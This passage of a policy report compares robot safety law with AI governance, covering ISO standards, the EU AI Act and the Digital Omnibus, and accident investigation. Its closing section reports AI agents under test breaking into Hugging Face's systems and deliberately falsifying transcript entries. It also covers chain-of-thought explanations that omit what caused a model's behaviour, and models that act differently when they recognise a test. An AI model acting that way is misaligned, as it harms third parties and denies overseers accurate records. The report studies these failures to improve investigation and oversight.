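| Defined use | Holds once the integrator gives the arm a task | Holds for one job in a closed area, but not for open-ended household help | Fails for the model, but can hold for a narrow application |
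| Listable hazards | Mostly holds | Falls and collisions are known, but misunderstandings are hard to list | Fails, although developers can list broad kinds of harm |
| Safe state | Holds with power off and brakes on | Holds only after a controlled manoeuvre | Holds for some services on the developer's own servers |
| Independent failures | Holds for worn parts, but not for shared software | Fails when robots share balancing software | Fails, because copies share the same faults |
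| Measurable failure rate | Holds for most hardware | No accepted figure for the balancing software | No accepted figure, and the rate depends on the use |

The first assumption fits general AI better than it seems to, because an industrial arm is also a general-purpose machine. ISO 10218 handles this by having the arm and the application assessed separately. A regulator could take a similar approach to a company that uses a general model to sort invoices. The company would state the use, list what could go wrong and limit what the software can access.

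This arrangement works only if the integrator narrows the use. An arm bolted down in a jar factory can do little besides its job there, but the model behind the invoice tool can still write malicious code if someone gets the right instruction through. A chatbot that answers any question has no integrator to narrow its use. Assessing applications separately would also miss a danger that comes from the model itself.

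Stopping a model can be easier than stopping a humanoid, which can fall over when its power is cut. If the model runs only on the developer's servers, a technician can end the program without the model's cooperation. But stopping it could disrupt a hospital that relied on it to schedule operations, so the safe state would have to include staff who could take over the scheduling.

### What is left without the numbers

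Much of the reasoning still applies, because machine safety starts with the possible harm and considers failure rates later. Under ISO 13849-1, engineers first ask how serious an injury could be, how often people are exposed to the hazard and whether they could avoid it. A serious injury, frequent exposure and little chance of escape require level e. If people have a fair chance of getting out of the way, level d is enough. Engineers then use the hourly failure rate to check whether their design reaches the required level.

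AI developers can roughly answer the first three questions. They might conclude that an agent with access to a water company's controls needs the strongest safeguards available. But they cannot yet complete the last step, which is to show that the safeguards are reliable enough. Some instead use a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence.

The order of risk reduction also applies to AI agents. A developer can design out a hazard by applying least functionality, for instance by giving an agent no access to the payment system. If the agent needs access, a separate program can act as a guard by blocking payments above a set amount. An instruction telling the model not to make large payments is closer to a warning label, because it only works if the model follows it. Ding and colleagues used the same idea when they could not certify a robot and surrounded it with equipment they could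 certify.

The reasoning about shared failures may be even more useful for AI than for robots. Suppose a model makes a dangerous mistake in 1 task out of 100, and a second model checking its work misses 1 mistake in 100. If the two fail independently, 1 mistake gets through in every 10,000 tasks. But if they share a blind spot that hides 10% of the first model's mistakes from the checker, about 1 gets through in every 900. Two copies of the same model could do much worse. A developer who cannot measure the overlap can still use a different kind of checker and avoid multiplying the two rates as if the failures were independent.

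Most of these lessons come from general machine safety rather than from robots. Humanoids add a less familiar problem, since engineers have to design a safe state that depends on complex, often learned, software continuing to work. Operators of AI systems that cannot simply be switched off face a similar problem. The people who write ISO 25785-1 may therefore gain experience that older machines could not provide.

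Without failure rates, it is much harder to decide whether a system passes. A regulator could still set requirements that an inspector can check by observation, such as cutting off an AI agent's access within ten seconds of an order. A successful test would show that the cut-off worked that day, but not that it would work in an emergency nobody had thought to test.

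## Can one legal framework cover both robots and advanced AI? The European test

The European Union has tried several ways of separating rules for robots from rules for AI. In 2017 the European Parliament asked for a law focused on robots. The AI Act of 2024 covered AI in general, took its structure from product-safety law and added a separate chapter for general-purpose models. In July 2026 the EU exempted machines from most of the Act.

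### The robot law that Parliament wanted

The European Parliament's resolution *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) called for legislation on the legal questions that robots and AI would raise over the next 10 to 15 years, starting with liability for damage. The Parliament had to ask the European Commission for this legislation because only the Commission can propose most EU laws. Members argued that existing liability rules work when someone can trace a robot's behaviour to a person who could have foreseen and avoided it, but they expected those rules to fail for robots that learn from their own experience.

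The resolution asked the Commission to consider or propose:

- a register of advanced robots, for categories that needed one;
- a European agency for robotics and AI, with its own budget and a staff of regulators and outside experts;
- compulsory insurance, as for cars, backed by a compensation fund;
- in the long run, a status of "electronic person" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, which would then be responsible for the damage they caused.

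Parliament also wanted advanced robots to carry a "black box" that recorded every transaction and the logic behind the robot's decisions. Some of these ideas would have suited software too, and Parliament mentioned in the resolution that AI might one day surpass human intellect. But its definition of a smart robot required "at least a minor physical support", so the register would not have covered a model running in a data centre.

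Most of the criticism concerned electronic personality. In March 2018 Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois, wrote an open letter asking the Commission to reject it. More than 150 experts had signed by April, according to Euronews (2018), and 257 by June, according to RENFORCE Blog's *Legal Status of Robots* (2018). The signatories thought science fiction had distorted the Parliament's view of robots. They argued that a legal status modelled on that of human beings could give robots rights, in conflict with the European Convention on Human Rights. They also thought a status modelled on that of companies was unsuitable.

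Researchers at a seminar in Utrecht raised further problems, RENFORCE Blog reports. One doubted that the EU had the power to create a new kind of legal person. They also questioned the definition of autonomy as the ability to make decisions and carry them out independently, since even a very simple program makes decisions in some sense, and somebody has to build every robot.

A practical objection to electronic personality is that a robot owns nothing, so it could pay damages only from a fund that people had filled. That fund could pay victims without the robot becoming a legal person. Electronic personality might even have protected manufacturers, because another option in the resolution would have limited the liability of those who paid into a fund. But Parliament listed electronic personality only as one of six options for the Commission to study, and it stated in the resolution that for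 the time being a human must be responsible.

The EU never created electronic persons, a general robot register or a robotics agency. Liability, which the Parliament had wanted to address first, is now governed mainly by general product law. The Commission proposed a directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025, while a separate 2024 directive extended the rules on defective products to software. The EU partly adopted the black box proposal, as a duty to keep logs.

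### What the AI Act took from product safety

In April 2021 the Commission proposed the AI Act and a new machinery law on the same day. Both follow the procedure that the EU already used for products such as lifts and toys:

1. The legislature sets essential requirements in general terms.
2. Standards bodies turn them into harmonised standards.
3. The manufacturer carries out a conformity assessment. For riskier products it has to involve a notified body, an outside organisation that a government has approved for the job.
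4. The manufacturer puts the CE marking on the product to declare that it meets EU law.
5. National market surveillance authorities check products on sale and can order a withdrawal or recall.

The AI Act applies this procedure to "high-risk" AI systems. A system can be high-risk because it is used for a purpose on a list of sensitive uses, such as selecting job applicants. It can also be high-risk because it is a product that already needs an outside assessment under another EU law, or a safety component of such a product.

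The AI Act borrowed both its procedure and its method from machine safety. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, requires manufacturers to reduce risk in the same three steps as ISO 12100. The AI Act requires the same order of steps for high-risk systems. Both laws also require the manufacturer to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse.

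| Subject | Machinery Regulation | What the AI Act added |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Covers the machine's whole lifetime, including foreseeable changes in its behaviour as it learns | Risks to fundamental rights, such as discrimination |
| Human control | Stop controls, and the ability to correct a self-evolving machine at all times | Oversight by people who understand the system's limits and can override its output |
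| Training data | No specific requirement | Data must be relevant and representative, and developers must check it for bias |
| Users' duties | Mostly left to workplace law | Duties for organisations that use high-risk systems, including telling workers about them |
| Banned uses | None | A list of prohibited practices |
| General-purpose models | None | A separate chapter |

This is good evidence that methods used for machines can carry over to AI, but weaker evidence that governing robots prepared Europe for AI. Machinery law was only one of twelve product laws that the Act originally treated this way. Medical devices follow a similar procedure, so lawmakers would have had much the same template even if they had never regulated robots.

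### Why general-purpose models needed separate rules

Product law depends on a product having a purpose. The Machinery Regulation defines a machine partly as linked parts joined "for a specific application", and the manufacturer assesses the risks of that application. A general-purpose model has no specific application, which is one reason legal scholars criticised the Commission's first draft of the AI Act. The draft had no chapter on such models until lawmakers added one during the negotiations.

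The chapter separates models from the AI systems that companies build with them, a distinction that artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 97* justifies by the need for legal certainty. A developer can supply a model as a download or through an online connection, and others may then modify it into a new model, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 97 Precise definition of individual AI systems*. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* justifies having rules on the grounds that one model can be the basis for many different systems.

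Machinery law has a category roughly comparable to AI models, "partly completed machinery", which an integrator builds into a finished installation. Its maker must give the integrator the information they need. The AI Act similarly requires model developers to give technical information to companies that build systems on their models.

The parallel is limited because partly completed machinery is, by definition, meant only to go into something else, while millions of people use general-purpose models directly through a chatbot. Some dangers also come from the model itself, and a company that builds the model into an invoice tool may not know about them.

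The Act therefore has stricter rules for models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. Developers have to test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and reduce the systemic risks they find. They also have to report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. These rules have applied since 2 August 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*.

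Lawmakers left much of the product-safety procedure out of the rules for general-purpose models. No notified body has to approve a model before its release, and the model carries no CE marking. Developers can follow a code of practice, but unlike a harmonised standard, the code does not create a legal presumption that they comply. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, welcome the move towards acting before harm occurs but doubt whether the rules are enforceable and will stay suitable as AI changes.

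The powers of product regulators carried over to advanced AI better than the procedure did. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) gives the AI Office, part of the European Commission, the role of a market surveillance authority for many systems whose maker also developed the underlying model. The Office can demand information, inspect premises, impose fines and order a withdrawal or recall. Many of these powers come from the EU's general law on checking products, so regulators can use powers written for physical goods against a company that sells access to a model.

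They may not be able to use it quickly. If a national authority asks the AI Office to act on one of these systems, the Office has up to four months to say whether it intends to. That may be acceptable for a badly documented hiring tool, but it is a long time if an AI agent is breaking into computer networks.

### Why machines left the AI Act

Annex I of the AI Act lists other product laws in two sections. For products under Section A, the Act's high-risk requirements apply directly, alongside the product's own law. For products under Section B, which has included cars and aircraft from the start, most of the Act does not apply. Instead, the Commission brings the AI requirements into the rules for each sector.

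Regulation 2026/1744, often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and moved machinery from Section A to Section B. The Commission must now add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules that it writes and that the Parliament or the national governments in the Council can veto. These must apply by 2 August 2028. The Commission has less freedom with machinery than with aviation, because it must ensure that the AI Act's relevant requirements "are reflected" rather than just take them "into account".

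The amendment to the Machinery Regulation came late in the negotiations. The Commission had not proposed it, as the proposal's title in the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) shows. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, by KAN, Germany's commission for occupational safety standards, says the amendment was presented at short notice and was contentious for a long time. In June the European Parliament approved the whole package by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.

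Industry mainly argued that manufacturers faced two assessments of the same machine. In its press release *AI omnibus* (2026), DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association for technology companies, claimed that the change would save a typical small or medium-sized manufacturer up to €600,000 in duplicated costs in the first year. DIGITALEUROPE based this industry figure on a report published by the German AI Association and the General Catalyst Institute, and the release does not break the costs down.

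The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) replied that the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplication, in a statement that Estonia's EAKL reposted as *AI Omnibus deal weakens worker safety protections* (2026). The Act's text supports the unions on procedure. It made the AI requirements part of the assessment that a product already needed, and it let manufacturers use a single risk-management system for both laws. But manufacturers would still have had to meet two sets of requirements, with two definitions of a safety component, and find a notified body qualified in both. The extra burden was probably real, though industriAll Europe, a federation of industrial unions, had reason to ask for evidence that it was disproportionate.

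Even some manufacturers were unhappy with the compromise. VDMA, the German machine builders' association, wanted machinery moved to Section B, but warned during the negotiations that added provisions were making the solution too complicated. It preferred the original rules to a partial one.

Critics feared that workers would lose protection. In *AI Omnibus deal*, EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, objected that machinery law was not designed for the full range of AI risks. EDRi argued that AI in machines can affect the pace of work, how closely employers monitor workers and whether workers can challenge decisions. It also criticised lawmakers for acting without a proper impact assessment.

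EDRi is right about fundamental rights, but machinery law also covers the pace of work. The Machinery Regulation directs designers to avoid a work rate set by the machine and to minimise psychological stress on the operator. Software that ranks or monitors workers can also be high-risk under the AI Act's separate list of sensitive uses, which the change left in place. The clearer loss is that the AI Act no longer requires employers to tell workers before using AI at work that is high-risk only because it is part of a machine, though it still requires this for other high-risk systems. The delegated acts can't easily restore the duty, because they can only add requirements on how manufacturers design and build machines.

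### One warehouse robot, before and after

Suppose a company makes a mobile robot that carries shelves around a warehouse. Its cameras feed a neural network trained to recognise people, and the robot stops when the network detects one. Because the network performs a safety function, the manufacturer has to work out which rules to follow.

| When the manufacturer sells the robot | Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024 | After the change of July 2026 |
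|---|---|---|
| Before 20 January 2027 | Old Machinery Directive | The same |
| 20 January to 1 August 2027 | Machinery Regulation | The same |
| 2 August 2027 to 1 August 2028 | Machinery Regulation and the AI Act's high-risk requirements | Machinery Regulation only |
| From 2 August 2028 | Machinery Regulation and the AI Act's high-risk requirements | Machinery Regulation with AI requirements added by delegated act |

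The direct effect is to delay AI-specific protections by a year. In Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers*, leaders of the ETUC complain that the safeguards will be held up until August 2028. But the same law postponed the AI Act's requirements for all AI built into products until then, so the robot's protections would have been delayed even if machinery had stayed in Section A instead of moving to Section B.

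In the meantime, the Machinery Regulation will still set rules for the robot's AI. Control systems with "self-evolving behaviour" must keep a machine within its defined task and movement space. While learning, the robot must not change its own settings in a way that could create a hazard. It must also withstand foreseeable attempts by outsiders to make it dangerous.

The manufacturer must make the robot record data on its safety decisions and ensure that the data is kept for a year. This requirement is narrower than the black box the Parliament wanted in 2017. The data is only for showing a national authority that the robot complies with the regulation, so a worker injured by the robot cannot use this provision to demand the data.

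None of these provisions deals specifically with how the manufacturer trained the network. If nearly all the training pictures showed people standing, the robot might fail to recognise a worker kneeling to pick up a box. The general rule that a fault must not create a hazard covers this mistake, but the AI Act would also have required the manufacturer to check beforehand that the pictures were representative. Ahmadi and Haas (2026), lawyers who advise on the change, point out that until standards are available, manufacturers still have to assess AI risks against the current state of the art. So a careful manufacturer would examine its training data anyway.

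The term "self-evolving" may also leave a gap. It clearly covers a network that keeps learning in the warehouse, but perhaps not one that the manufacturer trains once and then freezes, which is the more cautious way to build a safety function. The ETUC, in CEN-CENELEC's *'Don't Stop Me Now'*, says that the regulation requires independent assessment of machinery that uses AI in safety functions. If authorities decided that a frozen network was not self-evolving, the manufacturer might avoid that assessment. The network might then not count as high-risk AI either, because that status depends on the need for an independent assessment. In that case, the AI requirements would not apply to it under either version of the law.

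European law does not have one framework even for robots. The Machinery Regulation generally excludes household appliances that other EU product laws cover, which would include many robot vacuum cleaners. It also excludes cars, aircraft and machines designed for the military or police.

A humanoid robot that runs on a general-purpose model would fall under two sets of rules. The model's developer would answer to the AI Office under the AI Act's general-purpose chapter, while the robot's manufacturer would follow the Machinery Regulation. The manufacturer could still get the technical information that model developers must give to companies building on their models. But it would lose a more specific protection, the AI Act's requirement that suppliers agree in writing what information and access they will provide. That requirement no longer applies to AI in machines, and the Commission does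 not have to carry it over.

### Failed transfer or transfer in reverse?

The 2026 change does not prove that one law cannot cover robots and advanced AI. The EU had already given general-purpose models separate rules in 2024, and it kept them in 2026. The 2026 change separated AI inside machines from other high-risk systems, such as hiring software, few of which are advanced AI. The EU's stated reason was that two laws overlapped, not that robots and AI have different hazards.

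The AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models is better evidence for the sceptics. Lawmakers had a complete procedure for checking products before sale and chose not to apply it to the most capable models. This shows that the part of product law that relies on a stated purpose was hard to reuse, while the powers to investigate, fine and withdraw products were easier to reuse. It doesn't prove the procedure would have failed, since there were no harmonised standards for such models and many companies opposed strict rules.

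With the delegated acts, the EU plans to move several rules from AI law into machinery law, whereas people who see robots as preparation for advanced AI expect rules to pass from robots to AI. Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy (2026) lists risk management, data governance, technical documentation, quality management, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents among the AI Act duties that the new machinery requirements must reflect. Some of these, such as monitoring after sale, were already part of European product law. Machinery law would mainly gain attention to training data.

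The Machinery Regulation requires that people can correct a self-evolving machine at all times and that the machine stays within its task. The AI Act's general-purpose chapter contains no such specific requirements. Regulators could borrow the task limit for AI agents, though the principle of least functionality already offers them much the same thing.

### What the delegated acts would have to contain

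Whether AI law improves the rules for robots depends on text that the Commission has yet to finalise. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French body that follows occupational risks, likewise expects the effect to depend on the exact content of the delegated acts and how well they adapt the requirements to machines. For the warehouse robot, useful acts would include at least these:

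- **Scope.** They would need to cover learned safety functions whether or not the network keeps learning after sale. If the definition of high-risk AI leaves frozen networks out, the Commission would also have to settle that elsewhere in the law.
- **Training data.** The manufacturer would have to show that its data includes the people, postures, clothing and lighting the robot will meet.
- **Measured errors.** The manufacturer would have to state how often the network fails to detect a person and under what conditions, and an assessor would need a way to check the claim.
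- **Monitoring and reports.** The manufacturer would have to look for missed detections after sale and report serious incidents by a deadline. The AI Act normally allows no more than 15 days, or 10 after a death.

If the acts contain all this, AI law will have added safeguards on robots that machinery law lacked. A general instruction to use suitable data and achieve appropriate accuracy would technically reflect the AI Act, but it would leave assessors with little to check. If the acts mostly repeat what the Machinery Regulation already requires, the unions will have been right that the change lowered protection.

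The rule on measured errors would also matter most for advanced AI. Assessors would have to decide how much evidence is enough to trust a learned system with somebody's safety, and there is no accepted answer yet for general models. Because the network would have a narrow task, such as recognising people in a warehouse, assessors could find its mistakes by comparing its output with what actually happened. An AI regulator could learn from how they set the error limit and chose the test conditions, even if the limit itself did not apply to a chatbot.

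Software updates would remain a problem. Under the Machinery Regulation, a later change counts as a "substantial modification" only if the manufacturer had not foreseen or planned it, among other conditions. An update that makes the robot worse at detecting people could fall outside that definition because the manufacturer had planned to update the software. The original risk assessment should cover planned updates, but nobody can assess a network that the manufacturer has not yet trained. The delegated acts can add safety requirements for such updates but cannot change the definition, so only the Parliament and the Council could close that gap fully.

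## Does accident investigation carry over from robots to AI systems?

No assessment before sale will find every danger, so regulators also need to learn from accidents. Aviation does this through no-blame investigation. After a crash, investigators look for the causes to prevent similar crashes, and they leave guilt and compensation to the courts. Pilots and engineers are more likely to speak openly if nobody will use what they say to punish them.

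Such an investigation needs:

- data that somebody recorded before the accident and preserved afterwards;
- witnesses, including people who built or operated the machine;
- independent investigators with a legal right to the evidence;
- published findings;
- someone with a duty to act on them.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has most of these. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI point out in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* that aircraft operators must preserve wreckage and records, and that the board can issue subpoenas, talk to employees and hire outside experts. US law also keeps the board's conclusions out of lawsuits for damages. The duty to act is the weakest part, because the Department of Transportation must answer the board's recommendations within 90 days but may reject them.

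### A flight recorder for robots

In 2017, Winfield and Jirotka proposed that every robot carry an "ethical black box", similar to an aircraft's flight recorder. The European Parliament asked for a similar device the same year. In *Robot accident investigation* (2021), Winfield, Winkle and colleagues added a draft procedure for using the recorded data. They argued that accidents involving social robots, which work close to people, deserve investigations as rigorous as those for air and rail accidents.

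A recorder is most useful if investigators can read its data without first working out each manufacturer's format. The team built recorders for two small robots and then drafted a free, open standard. According to Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022), designers could also use the data to fix faults, a robot could use it to explain its actions when a user asks, and manufacturers could adapt one recorder to many robots. The first draft specified only what data to save and in what format. It did not settle who may read the data or how long anyone must keep it, which are the questions that matter most to a householder.

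The recorder is also meant to help establish who is responsible for an accident, which is hard to reconcile with no-blame investigation. A manufacturer has a reason to record less if it expects an injured customer's lawyer to read the log.

IEEE 7001, a transparency standard published in 2021, rates a system's transparency from 0 to 5 separately for users, the public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. A care robot might give clear explanations to the person it helps but leave an investigator with nothing to examine. Designers can use the standard to rate an existing system or to specify a new one. It doesn't set a minimum level, so someone else has to require a good rating for investigators.

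### An accident staged in a warehouse

RoboTIPS, a British research project on responsible robots, tested the recorder and the procedure together in February 2024. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes how volunteers acted out a workplace accident at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory. One volunteer wore a real exoskeleton, a powered frame around the arms that helps the wearer lift up to 6 kilograms.

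In the story, a worker called Paul wears the exoskeleton to lift boxes onto high shelves, while his colleague Mike scans the labels and supervises him. An argument between them turns into a scuffle, and Mike falls and hurts his back. Mike claims Paul used the exoskeleton's strength to push him, which Paul denies. Mike goes home. Paul's manager advises him to take a break, but he carries on without waiting for another supervisor. A box then falls on his face, and the new supervisor finds him unconscious. Paul later says the exoskeleton stopped responding and kept him from shielding his face.

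The volunteers improvised their lines. Only the person playing Paul knew the whole plot, so that he would not be frightened, and the others first saw the accident as they acted it out. Two volunteer investigators, who knew the type of robot but nothing about the story, arrived afterwards. They inspected the scene and the exoskeleton, interviewed six people, including a manufacturer's representative, and then examined the log.

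The ethical black box saved 12 values every second. Four measured electrical activity in the wearer's biceps and triceps, and two were the signals that switched on the elbow motors. The other six were the position, turning force and temperature of each elbow. On the day, a minor fault kept the recorder from capturing the muscle-sensor data.

The investigators soon realised that they had two accidents to explain, and they explained Paul's with high confidence. Every value in the log had dropped to zero, which they took as proof that the exoskeleton had lost power. The organisers had planned a power cut. The investigators also found that Paul had ignored his manager's advice and broken the rule about supervision.

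The investigators had low confidence in their account of Mike's fall. The log showed no movement of the exoskeleton's arms during the scuffle, so Paul might not have pushed him, but they could not be sure without the muscle data. Even a complete log might not have been enough, because a shove can take less than a second and a recorder that saves one reading a second can miss it.

The investigators made four recommendations:

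- co-workers should always keep a minimum safe distance from the person wearing the exoskeleton;
- a senior manager's instruction to stop work or wait for a supervisor should be mandatory;
- the exoskeleton should have a fail-safe system so that it can't freeze under load when the power fails;
- an alarm should tell the wearer if the muscle sensors have failed.

The last two would protect people from two faults that the trial had exposed, one planned and one accidental. In its debriefing, the team also realised that a broken recorder could produce the zeros that the paper calls "clear and unambiguous" evidence of a power failure. It proposed a "heartbeat", a regular entry that confirms the robot is on and working. Paul's testimony supported the investigators' reading of the zeros, and the organisers could confirm it, but after a real accident investigators might have only the testimony.

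Neither investigator was an expert on exoskeletons, and they found the data hard to interpret without a tool to plot or replay it. In hindsight, they would have read the log before the interviews to ask better questions. But they warned that logs can mislead investigators because they "tell only part of the story".

A staged trial can test whether investigators reach the right answer when the organisers already know it, and can reveal what data the investigators lack, but it can't test how they would cope with a manufacturer that feared a lawsuit or a worker who feared dismissal. The exoskeleton's manufacturer helped to plan the trial. The lead investigator, Carl Macrae, had co-written the 2021 framework, so an inspector new to the method might do worse. Real investigations also involve larger teams and take weeks or months, while RoboTIPS staged the accident and the investigation on one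 day. Nobody was obliged to follow the recommendations.

### Homes and public roads

If Paul's accident had been real, Britain's Health and Safety Executive could have investigated it because it happened at work. Winfield and Studley noted that no agency is responsible for investigating such accidents in private homes. If a robot lawnmower injured someone, its ethical black box might contain the explanation, but no investigator would examine it.

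Accident investigation is much more developed for self-driving cars. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board used the car's records to reconstruct what its software had done. The software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the collision, but it kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unidentified object. Each time, it disregarded her earlier movements, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber had not designed the software to account for pedestrians outside a crossing. The company relied on a safety driver to brake in an emergency, but she was looking at her phone.

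In its November 2019 report, the board gave the driver's distraction as the probable cause. It also listed contributing failings by others, including Uber's poor safety culture and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. A court deciding whether to punish the driver would have had less reason to examine all of these.

Uber stopped testing on public roads for nine months and changed its software and safety procedures. The board recommended that the US road-safety regulator require companies to submit safety assessments before testing on public roads, but the regulator left the assessments voluntary. In 2021 the regulator ordered companies to report serious crashes involving automated driving, at first within a day and, since 2025, within five days.

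Crash reports can show, for example, that one company's cars keep hitting parked vehicles, while an investigation can explain why. Reporting requirements are also enforceable. In 2024 the robotaxi company Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million because it had not reported that one of its cars dragged a pedestrian.

### Who investigated the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and code. The break-in is a useful test of whether robot accident investigation carries over to AI systems, because the agents had no bodies and the incident was serious enough to prompt several investigations.

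Investigators first had to find out whose AI was responsible, a problem that rarely arises when a robot injures someone, because the robot is at the scene. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, three days after it ended. According to OpenAI's August technical report, an alert on 19 July led its staff to suspicious activity in their own systems. The next day they found Hugging Face login credentials among files they had preserved. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials in responding to the break-in, and its investigation had found signs of OpenAI's systems. OpenAI (2026) announced the connection on 21 July.

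Hugging Face reconstructed events from its own records. OpenAI investigated internally with help from outside experts, including the security company CrowdStrike, which it retained to assist its lawyers. Companies often investigate security breaches through lawyers, partly because this can keep the investigators' work out of court. This protection helps a company facing lawsuits but does little to help other developers learn from the accident.

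OpenAI also invited METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms. On 29 July the parties agreed on seven questions, including one OpenAI had asked for. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood then spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the evidence.

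OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its own investigation and its plans to prevent another incident. An air accident investigator would normally consider all three.

Within those limits, METR obtained a lot of evidence by asking OpenAI for data, though it could not search the company's systems directly. OpenAI first searched for signs of the intrusion and provided about 285 transcripts, which are records of what individual agents did. After METR described the gaps in the evidence, OpenAI provided nearly 1,200 transcripts from a broader search, including some from the first set. METR also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers and praised the company's openness. But a less cooperative company could have refused the second request.

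OpenAI and METR published their reports on 26 August, 44 days after the break-in ended. The reports were 37 and 91 pages long, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The NTSB took 20 months to finish its report on the Tempe crash, but published a preliminary account after about two months. An invited investigation can be fast, which matters when developers release new models every few months.

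Under the agreement, OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. METR also discloses that its staff worried the report might discourage AI developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. Investigators who can enter without an invitation have much less reason to worry about this.

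In September, US Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asking whether the company had restricted the investigators. He cited reports that OpenAI had dictated the terms and that other researchers had since found weeks of related activity on a public website. METR's account partly answers him. OpenAI limited the dates and topics but provided more data when METR asked. Still, investigators restricted to one incident can't establish whether it belongs to a pattern, and METR lists that question among those it did not cover.

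| What an investigation needs | Exoskeleton trial | Tempe crash | Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserved data | 12 values a second, with the muscle-sensor data missing | The car's sensor, software and video records | About 1,300 transcripts, but no access to the main model |
| Witnesses | Six people playing roles | The safety driver and Uber employees | Nine OpenAI researchers |
| Independent investigators | Two volunteers, one a co-author of the framework | Staff of a federal agency | Three researchers invited by OpenAI |
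| Legal access | None, but everyone cooperated | Subpoena power | None, so OpenAI decided what to provide |
| Published findings | A research paper | A preliminary and a final public report | Two reports, with OpenAI able to redact METR's |
| Duty to act | None | The transport department had to answer, but not to comply | None created by METR's findings |

The Hugging Face investigation most resembles the Tempe one in its data and publication, but its legal access was much weaker. OpenAI has since published a plan to improve its security and monitoring, but METR's report did not oblige any public authority to respond. Some AI laws require developers to report serious incidents, but a regulator that receives a report may still lack the power or skill to investigate.

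### What a log can show when the machine has learned its behaviour

A log can show what a machine did more easily than why it did it. In the exoskeleton trial, the zeros showed that the power had failed, but no reading could have shown that one of the organisers had cut it off. An investigator with only the log would have had to test the battery and wiring to look for the cause. The Uber car's records were more informative because engineers had programmed categories such as "bicycle" into the software, which logged the category it selected. But even those records could not fully explain why a trained network selected one category over another.

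The transcripts in the Hugging Face investigation included each agent's chain of thought, the text that a model writes while it works through a problem. This text seems to give investigators better evidence than they get from a robot, because it reads like an explanation of the agent's reasons, but it may leave out what caused the behaviour.

A model's explanation can look sincere and still omit the factor that decided its answer, as researchers at the AI developer Anthropic showed in 2025. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at one of the answers. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably influenced it. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its chain of thought only about a quarter of the time. The experiment used simple questions and an older model, so the figure doesn't apply directly to agents that work for days.

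The same experiment suggests that investigators should treat a model's stated reason as a hypothesis. They can run the model again with that reason removed and see whether its behaviour changes. For example, if an agent wrote that it broke a rule because its task was impossible, they could give it the same task in a form it could complete.

METR asked for this kind of access soon after the break-in. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search training data for similar behaviour. For the most thorough investigations, it also suggests removing part of the training data to see how it affected the model. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

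METR could not run the main model behind the break-in because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI told METR that its own researchers could not use it either. Restricting access to a dangerous model is sensible, but it prevented the most informative test. A law on preserving evidence could require the developer to keep a copy of the model and let investigators run it in an isolated facility.

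Such a law would give AI investigators an advantage over those who investigate robot accidents. Nobody can repeat a warehouse accident exactly, as the RoboTIPS team acknowledged, but investigators can rerun the same model from the same starting point thousands of times. They would still have to allow for models that recognise a test and behave differently.

The amount of evidence is another problem. Many transcripts were millions of words or word fragments long, so METR had AI agents read most of them. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the break-in. They overlooked a large amount of data while preparing one draft chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR found no case in which the agents deliberately deceived it, but was not confident that it would have noticed. A model and its checker may share blind spots, so using a model from a different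 developer might have been safer.

The transcripts were also incomplete, covering a little over 90% of the relevant activity by METR's estimate. More than 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had deliberately falsified, though the cases METR found were small and obvious. Flight recorders don't have this problem, since aircraft don't falsify their own logs. A recorder for AI agents should therefore save its data somewhere the agents cannot reach. The exoskeleton's recorder did something somewhat similar by sending its readings to a separate laptop.

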